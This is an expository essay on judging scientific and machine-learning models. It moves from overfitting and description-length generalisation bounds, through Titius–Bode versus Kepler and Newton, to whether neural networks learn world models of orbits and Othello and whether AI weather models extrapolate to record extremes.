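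The formula works by repeating the map x → 4x(1 − x). It starts from α and applies the map τ times to get from each data point to the next. Each application doubles an angle, which moves the angle's binary digits one place to the left. So if we convert the data to angles and write their binary digits one after another as a single number, the formula returns the data points in order. With τ = 8, a thousand data points need an α with about 2,400 decimal digits.

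Boué fitted 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index this way, using about 230 digits. The formula matches all 95 days and then produces random values, because it has run out of digits that anyone chose. With k = 1, Akaike's criterion would penalise it less than a straight line. (The mathematics behind the criterion doesn't cover such a formula, since it assumes that small changes in a parameter make small changes in the fit.)

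Very large neural networks can have far more parameters than training examples and still predict well. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The researchers replaced the category labels with random ones, so there was no pattern to learn. The networks still fitted the training photographs perfectly, but got 90 per cent of new ones wrong, as random guessing would. With the true labels, similar networks fit the training photographs just as closely and also *generalise*, meaning they do well on new ones.

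*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this troubled theorists. On the classical account, a model generalises because it comes from a class too simple to fit noise. These networks fit the random labels, so their class is not that simple, and the classical account can't explain why they generalise when trained on the true labels.

### Measuring a model by its description

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theorists already had the tools to explain this. Instead of asking what a type of model could fit, they can ask how simple the fitted model turned out to be. Suppose someone can describe the trained model in C bits, using a code fixed before seeing the data. If it learned from n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

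error rate on new data ≤ error rate on training data + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. If a network can be compressed to a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, then with 95 per cent confidence its error rate on new photographs is at most 24 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised random labels needs about 3.3 bits per label, or about 166,000 bits in all. The last term then exceeds 1, so the formula rightly gives no guarantee. Wilson cites a published guarantee of at most 16.6 per cent error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

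The same measure also works for Boué's formula, which has only one parameter. Writing that parameter down takes as many bits as writing down the data.

A model can be flexible and still favour simple solutions. Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty that grows steeply for higher powers. On simple data it uses only the low powers, but it can still fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson thinks large networks behave similarly, and that adding parameters often strengthens their bias towards simple solutions.

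Storing each weight of a network with fewer digits shortens its description, but the length still grows with the number of weights, however little the network has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter description of language models. A student model generates possible training texts, and a teacher model trained on real text selects which of them the student learns from. Anyone with the list of selections can rebuild the student, and the list is short because each selection takes few bits to record when student and teacher nearly agree.

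At equal accuracy, larger models had shorter descriptions, even though they had up to about a hundred times as many parameters. Qiu and colleagues also obtained the best guarantees so far for language models with around a billion parameters. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million *tokens* (words or parts of words), the guarantee was best after about one pass, then worsened as the model began to memorise. But the method describes the student rather than the teacher. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models compress better partly because the method uses more computation on them.

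Researchers still disagree about where the preference for simple solutions comes from. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) notes that most attribute it to gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. A newer view is that it comes from the structure of the networks.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a result that supports the newer view. They studied picking a network at random from all those that fit the data exactly, which nobody could do in practice. Suppose a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, could have produced the data. Then a network of width W and depth D, picked this way to fit n examples, has an error rate of at most about wdWD/n, leaving out constants and logarithms. For w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 200,000, although the large network has about ten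 million weights. The bound is this small because a large network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways, so the settings that generalise far outnumber those that fit the examples by accident.

The guarantee weakens quickly when some labels are wrong. If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the limit on the error rate is about Wε, where W is the width, so at a width of 1,000, one wrong label in a thousand makes the limit useless. The theorem also applies only if a small network could have produced the data. Such theories can explain why a model that prefers simple solutions succeeds when the world has a simple pattern, but they can't show that the world has one.

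### Two rules about the planets

In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Titius published a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, which Johann Bode later made famous. In astronomical units, where the Earth's distance is 1, the distances are 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury is an exception, with a distance of 0.4, and the rule includes a position between Mars and Jupiter where no planet was known. The rule matched the distances of all six planets then known to within about 5 per cent.

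Johannes Kepler's third law, published in 1619, relates a planet's average distance a from the Sun to the time T it takes to orbit it. With a in astronomical units and T in years, T² = a³. Astronomers later found three more bodies to test both rules on.

| Body and year of discovery | Actual distance | Titius–Bode | Period in years | Distance from Kepler's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus, 1781 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 84.0 | 19.2 |
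| Ceres, 1801 | 2.77 | 2.8 | 4.60 | 2.77 |
| Neptune, 1846 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 164.8 | 30.1 |

The Titius–Bode rule passed two tests on new data before it failed. Neither success was very surprising. If the next planet could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 2.2 times as far out as Saturn, roughly the range of spacings among the others, a random guess would have come within 2 per cent of Uranus about one time in thirteen. Ceres was even easier to predict, because anyone who assumed equal ratios between the successive distances of Mars, the missing body and Jupiter would have put it at 2.8 astronomical units.

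Titius also had a lot of freedom in fitting his rule. It has three adjustable numbers (0.4, 0.3 and the factor of 2), an exception for Mercury and a gap, all chosen to suit six planets. Kepler's law has a single constant, which the Earth's orbit fixes. Every other planet then tests the law, and so does every comet that orbits the Sun. A comet that returns every 75 years, like Halley's, must have an average distance from the Sun 17.8 times the Earth's. The Titius–Bode rule has no orbit at that distance and doesn't explain why comets should be exempt.

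The comparison is slightly unfair, because the two rules do different things. Kepler's law gives a planet's distance only if its period is known, and would hold just as well if Neptune were at 38.8. It succeeds partly because it doesn't predict how the planets are spaced, which Titius tried to do.

### What a theory rules out

In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argue that psychologists often make the mistake of believing a theory with adjustable parameters just because it fits the data closely. They say a reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any of them was plausible.

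The straight line's fit to the ten measurements counts in its favour because the results could have ruled the line out. A relation that levels off would often be plausible, a straight line can't fit one, and errors of about half a unit are small enough to reveal the levelling. With errors of about ten units, the line might have fitted just as well by the usual statistical standards, but so would a curve that levelled off. The degree-9 polynomial fails the first step of the test because no set of ten results could have contradicted it.

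Roberts and Pashler knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to clear progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's work. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that Kepler's work was an example of good practice, because it was clear how his theory limited the possible data and easy to see that the data might have contradicted it.

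Similarly, the physicist David Deutsch proposes in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a good explanation is *hard to vary* while still accounting for what it is supposed to account for. In one Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. A storyteller could change the gods or their motives and still explain winter. The modern explanation, based on the tilt of the Earth's axis, is harder to change because the same tilt has to account for the height of the noon Sun and for the southern hemisphere having summer when the north has winter.

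Valentine, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, proposed in 2017 that a good model has *gears*, meaning parts that constrain one another. He tests for them by asking what else we would learn if the model's predictions failed, whether one part could be different while the rest stayed true, and whether someone who forgot one part could work it out from the others.

Kepler's law passes the last test if Newton's law of gravitation is part of the model. A planet on a circular orbit accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²a/T², and the Sun's gravity produces an acceleration of GM/a², where M is the Sun's mass. Setting these equal gives T² = 4π²a³/GM, so someone who forgot whether distance was squared or cubed could work it out. But the 0.3 in the Titius–Bode rule can only be recovered by fitting the rule to the planets' distances again.

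In 1619, though, Newton had not been born, and Kepler's law was only a pattern in the data, with no known mechanism behind it. Even so, it already passed Roberts and Pashler's test.

All three proposals leave something important vague. Roberts and Pashler's test depends on which other results were plausible, and people with different background knowledge can disagree about that. Deutsch gives no way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary. If any one coefficient of the degree-9 polynomial changes, the curve no longer passes through all ten points, so in one sense the polynomial is hard to vary. Deutsch could reply that infinitely many other curves pass through the same points, but then the answer depends on which changes count. Valentine's tests depend on what belongs to the model, as Kepler's law shows.

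A model can also have gears and be wrong. In 1596 Kepler proposed that the five regular solids, nested inside one another, set the spacing of the planets' orbits. He could choose the order of the solids but not their proportions, and anyone who forgot a ratio could work it out again. The model placed a cube between Saturn and Jupiter, which made Saturn's distance from the Sun √3, or 1.73, times Jupiter's, when the true ratio is 1.83. Because there are only five regular solids, the model also required exactly six planets, and Uranus was later found to be a seventh.

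## Whether a model holds in new tasks and changed conditions

Kepler's third law passed its tests on Uranus, Ceres and Neptune, but each test checked only whether the law predicted distance from the Sun given the orbital period. Held-out data have a similar limitation, because they come from the same source as the fitting data. A more demanding test is whether a model still works after someone has changed the system, and whether it can answer questions it wasn't fitted to answer.

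### Acting on a system

A low barometer reading predicts rain well, but not if someone has moved the needle. Suppose the air pressure is low on 30 per cent of days, and it rains on 80 per cent of those days and 10 per cent of the others. If the needle is left alone, a reading of "low" means an 80 per cent chance of rain. If someone fixes the needle at "low" every day, it will rain on 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 10 = 31 per cent of days, as often as before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the 80 per cent as P(rain | low) and the 31 per cent as P(rain | do(low)), where "do" means that someone set the value instead of observing it. Testing on held-out data from ordinary days would not reveal the difference, because nobody touched the needle on those days.

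James Woodward bases understanding on knowing what would have happened if things had been different, and he uses *interventions* to decide which relations are explanatory. An intervention on X changes X without affecting Y except through X. A relation between X and Y is *invariant* if it holds under at least some interventions on X. The relation between a barometer's needle and the rain breaks down when someone moves the needle by hand, but the relation between the temperature and pressure of a sealed box of gas still holds when someone heats the box. Some relations are invariant only within a range. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it, but only until the weight is heavy enough to deform it permanently. Such a relation can still explain, so Woodward doesn't require explanations to use laws that hold everywhere.

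In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument against the statistical models that governments used to choose policies. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation, because firms mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own products. As long as people expect inflation of 2 per cent, the record will follow the formula

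unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation.

A government that relies on this formula might aim for 6 per cent inflation to bring unemployment down to 3 per cent. But once people expect 6 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 per cent while inflation stays at 6 per cent.

According to the *Lucas critique*, a relation in past data may depend on how people responded to past policy, so it can change when the policy does. Lucas accepted that models built on such relations could forecast well in the short run, but argued that this was no evidence that they could evaluate policies. He wanted economists to build models from people's preferences and the available technology, which he expected to change less. But preferences can also change, and the critique doesn't show how much a given relation will shift under a new policy.

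### How Newton's law led to Neptune

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravitation give the same forecast for a single planet going around the Sun. But an ellipse describes only the size, shape and position of an orbit, so when a planet strays from its ellipse, an astronomer who has only Kepler's ellipses can only fit another one. Under Newton's law, a planet that strays must be pulled by another body, which has some mass and lies in some direction.

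By the mid-1840s, Uranus was about a fifteenth of the full Moon's width from its predicted position, even after astronomers had allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed that an unknown planet was responsible and worked backwards from the errors to find it. That planet, Neptune, was ahead of Uranus until about 1821 and pulled it forwards. After Uranus overtook it, Neptune pulled Uranus back. Neptune has about 1/19,000 of the Sun's mass and comes within about 11 astronomical units of Uranus, which is 19 from the Sun. At its strongest, Neptune's pull on Uranus is therefore about (19/11)²/19,000, or one six-thousandth, of the Sun's.

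On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier and Adams had both started from roughly the distance that the Titius–Bode rule gives, which was much too large. Le Verrier's final orbit still put the planet about 36 astronomical units from the Sun instead of 30, but he had also overestimated its mass, and the two errors partly cancelled.

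Engineers can test Newton's law in a way nobody could with a planet, by firing a spacecraft's engine to change its orbit. They can use the law to calculate the new orbit, while an ellipse fitted to the spacecraft's earlier positions describes only the old one.

### A network that forecasts orbits

You can't tell from a good forecasting record whether a forecaster works like Kepler's ellipses or like Newton's law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues looked for this difference in a neural network by asking whether it had a *world model*, a representation of the states and rules that generate the data, which can be used for questions other than the one the network was trained on. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa describes Newton's contribution as ideas "able to generalize to new tasks".

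Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, but left out the planets' gravitational pull on one another. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its R² was above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. Its typical error a hundred steps ahead was about a thirtieth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

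The researchers then *fine-tuned* the network (continued its training on a new task) to predict the force on a planet. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of the real solar system, but its predictions at the other points were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to look for the law behind its answers.

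In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and three didn't include the distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues also ran the program on answers from a simple method that received the true state, including the masses, and based each answer on the two most similar examples. The program recovered Newton's law from those answers in all five samples.

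Vafa and colleagues included the true force at two points of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Without those values the comparison would be unfair, because a light planet's mass makes almost no difference to its orbit, so nobody could work out the force on it from its positions alone. Within one orbit the masses stay the same, so the other forces depend only on the distance between the bodies. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the formula for its forces was still wrong.

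The network probably doesn't use these five formulas as laws, because the program has to return some formula even when the answers follow no law, and it could easily return a different one for each sample. The failure to recover Newton's law is better evidence than the particular formulas. Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the task to three language models, including OpenAI's o3, and most of their answers were poor. Those models date from 2025, so this is little evidence about current ones.

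### Which cases a network treats as alike

A network could get forces wrong and still represent most of Newton's mechanics. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. When a network learns from few examples, the cases it treats as alike reveal its inductive bias. They created 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on the true state, fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each, and compared the copies' answers on new cases. A network that uses the state should give similar answers for similar states and different answers for different ones, but the orbit network often did the opposite.

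Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. They trained the networks on lists of moves without showing them the board, and a transformer's first choice for the next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. For the probe, they gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned copies of the transformer on 100 labelled examples. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 for giving such lists the same label and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale from 0 (an uninformative network) to 1 (a perfect one).

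The networks were especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong. But the incorrect board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so predicting those moves didn't require getting every disc right.

Training on Othello still helped the transformer with other tasks. After fine-tuning to judge which player had more discs, it was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a transformer that had never trained on the game. Yet its two probe scores were no better than the untrained transformer's. So the network had learned something reusable about the board that these scores didn't detect, and a low score doesn't show that a network has learned only its original task.

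### Getting a network to use forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure with orbits partly on how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. To an untrained network, the symbols for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than any other two, so it has to learn from the data which intervals are close together. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained network's internal codes, they reached an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly calculate a force that depends on them.

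Liu and colleagues used a simpler problem, with one planet and a star of constant mass, and gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, the network's errors built up until, in its predictions, the planet fell into the star or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to correct small errors. Then they varied how many past positions it could use.

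Under Newton's law, two are enough here. If r₀ and r₁ are the planet's last two positions, a short time t apart, the next one is approximately

r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ + at²,

where a is the acceleration that the star's gravity produces at r₁. Without gravity the planet would continue in a straight line to 2r₁ − r₀. In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (1, 0) to (0.980, 0.199) in a time of 0.2. The acceleration there is −r₁, so the formula puts the next position at (0.9209, 0.3894). The true position is (0.9211, 0.3894). A network that has only two positions therefore needs something like the force to forecast well.

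Liu and colleagues used *linear probes* to find out what the networks represented. A linear probe estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal values. The table gives the approximate R² for each quantity.

| Past positions available | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions forecast better, although it represented forces less accurately. Fitting an ellipse to a long record averages out the errors in individual positions. With only two positions, 0.2 time units apart, an error in one of them causes an error five times as large in the planet's estimated velocity.

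The model that best forecasts these orbits is therefore not the best model of gravity. If a heavy second planet arrived, the orbit would no longer be an ellipse, and fitting ellipses more accurately would help little. Someone with Newton's law could add the new planet's pull to the star's. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that represent forces will work better in conditions outside their training.

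Their reply also doesn't show that the new network would pass Vafa and colleagues' tests. Two positions are enough only because every star in the simpler problem has the same mass. In the original data, one star could be ten times as heavy as another, and two positions can't reveal which star is pulling the planet. The published summary of *From Kepler to Newton* calls the added assumptions "simple general" ones that need little knowledge of the law. But restricting the network to exactly two positions assumes that a planet's position and velocity are enough to determine its future, which is a substantial part of Newton's mechanics.

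A linear probe can find a quantity that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network stores only a planet's distance r, and r always lies between 1 and 1.2. Over that range, 1/r² is nearly a straight line, so a linear probe would find the "force" with an R² of about 0.995. (The distances in Liu and colleagues' data vary much more, so this can't explain their result.) Vafa and colleagues point out that if several versions of the state can all be calculated from a network's internal values, a probe can't show which one the network uses. Researchers would get better evidence by changing the values that encode the force and checking whether the predicted path bends as it should. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a researcher has to know what to probe for, which is a serious limitation when the goal is to discover an unknown law.

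### Unprecedented storms and record heat

For learned weather models, the most important changed conditions are extremes missing from their training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained a model called FourCastNet after removing every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed nearly all hurricanes and typhoons of Category 3 and above. They then tested the model on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest kind.

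The retrained model forecast ordinary weather as well as the complete version did, but not the strongest storms. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 kilometres an hour in a day. The retrained model forecast that the storm would weaken at first and that its central pressure would stay above 980 hectopascals for five days. Almost all the complete version's forecasts went below 970, the level of a Category 5 storm. A third version was trained with the same amount of data removed at random, but with the strong storms kept. It did about as well as the complete one, so the shortage of data did not cause the retrained model's errors.

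FourCastNet did much better if it had trained on strong storms in another ocean. Versions trained without the strong storms of just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, still forecast that storms there would intensify, though usually less accurately than the version trained on all the storms. Training on deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics didn't help, probably because different processes drive them. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of storm, but it gives unusually clear evidence about extrapolation because Sun and colleagues controlled what was in the training data.

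In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of real weather from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned model with those from HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. Over the whole of 2020, the learned models mostly did better. But where the temperature or wind broke the local record for that month, HRES was more accurate at almost all lead times. The learned models' errors also grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record, which Zhang and colleagues took as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation.

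Some of this pattern would appear even with perfect learning, because training to minimise squared error, or something similar, pulls forecasts towards the average. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A perfectly trained model would forecast 38 °C. Such days that turn out hotter than 40 °C average 41.1 °C, so the forecast seems about 3 degrees too low on those days. On days hotter than 42 °C, it seems nearly 5 degrees too low. HRES is a single run of the physical equations rather than an average, so it doesn't smooth out extremes in this way.

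Zhang and colleagues, aware of the danger of selecting cases by outcome, also compared cases in which the forecast itself broke the record. HRES still did better, a result that is harder to attribute to selection. But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that the ranking for temperature records can reverse depending on which reconstruction of past weather the forecasts are judged against. The learned models were more accurate on heat and cold records when judged against ERA5, but HRES was more accurate when the same models were judged against ECMWF's own starting states. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors either way.

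Ensembles allow a fairer comparison, because a record can appear in some of the runs even if the average stays below it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two learned ensembles on record heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every run in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the learned ensembles. Standard statistical corrections reduced ECMWF's figure to between 9 and 16 per cent, but the learned ensembles still gave better probabilities. Against measurements from weather stations, the learned ensembles missed about half of the records and ECMWF's missed 62 to 63 per cent.

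Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that learned ensembles did better than ECMWF's on heat and cold records when forecasts were scored against ERA5, but the results for wind were mixed. For heat far beyond the old records, much of the advantage came from fewer false alarms. When such heat did occur, two-day forecasts from WeatherNext 2, one of the best learned ensembles, were 18 per cent less accurate than ECMWF's. There were only 28 such cases, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and reported that those in operational use improved the forecasts in several respects.

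These successes are compatible with FourCastNet's failure. A temperature that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on global data may have many examples of similar weather. This could also explain why GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, as Zhang and colleagues note. The retrained FourCastNet had no strong tropical storms from any region in its training data. Forecasting a local record is therefore a weaker test of extrapolation than it appears. It remains unclear how well the newer ensembles would forecast a kind of storm that appears nowhere in their training data.

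### Adequate for which purpose?

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that we should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. She writes mainly about climate models, whose builders already know they are inaccurate in many ways, so it makes little sense to test whether they are true. A map of an underground railway that distorts distances is adequate for deciding where to change trains, but not for deciding whether to walk. On this view, a model's success with past data supports using it for a new purpose only if that success is relevant to the new purpose. For instance, the retrained FourCastNet's good forecasts of ordinary weather were no evidence that it could forecast a Category 5 hurricane.

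Hassanzadeh and colleagues take a similar view of learned models that lack the butterfly effect. They point out that many physics-based models are designed to leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computing power to simulate and hardly affect the weather. They consider the absence of small, fast motions from the training data an advantage for forecasting large-scale weather some days ahead, but a defect for studying the limits of predictability or simulating the climate over long periods.

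One objection to the adequacy view is that purposes change, sometimes without anyone noticing. A government may adopt the inflation formula to forecast next year's unemployment and later use it to choose a policy, but the evidence that supported the first use doesn't support the second. Parker could reply that people who expect new questions have a broader purpose, and can judge a model by how well it serves that. This is reasonable, but judging the model that way still requires evidence that it holds under interventions and in tasks outside the original fit.

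Passing such tests doesn't guarantee success with the next question either. Le Verrier had used Newton's law to predict Neptune from the motion of Uranus. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than the law implied, and again proposed an unseen planet, this time close to the Sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it does not exist. Newton's law was not quite accurate enough for Mercury, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.
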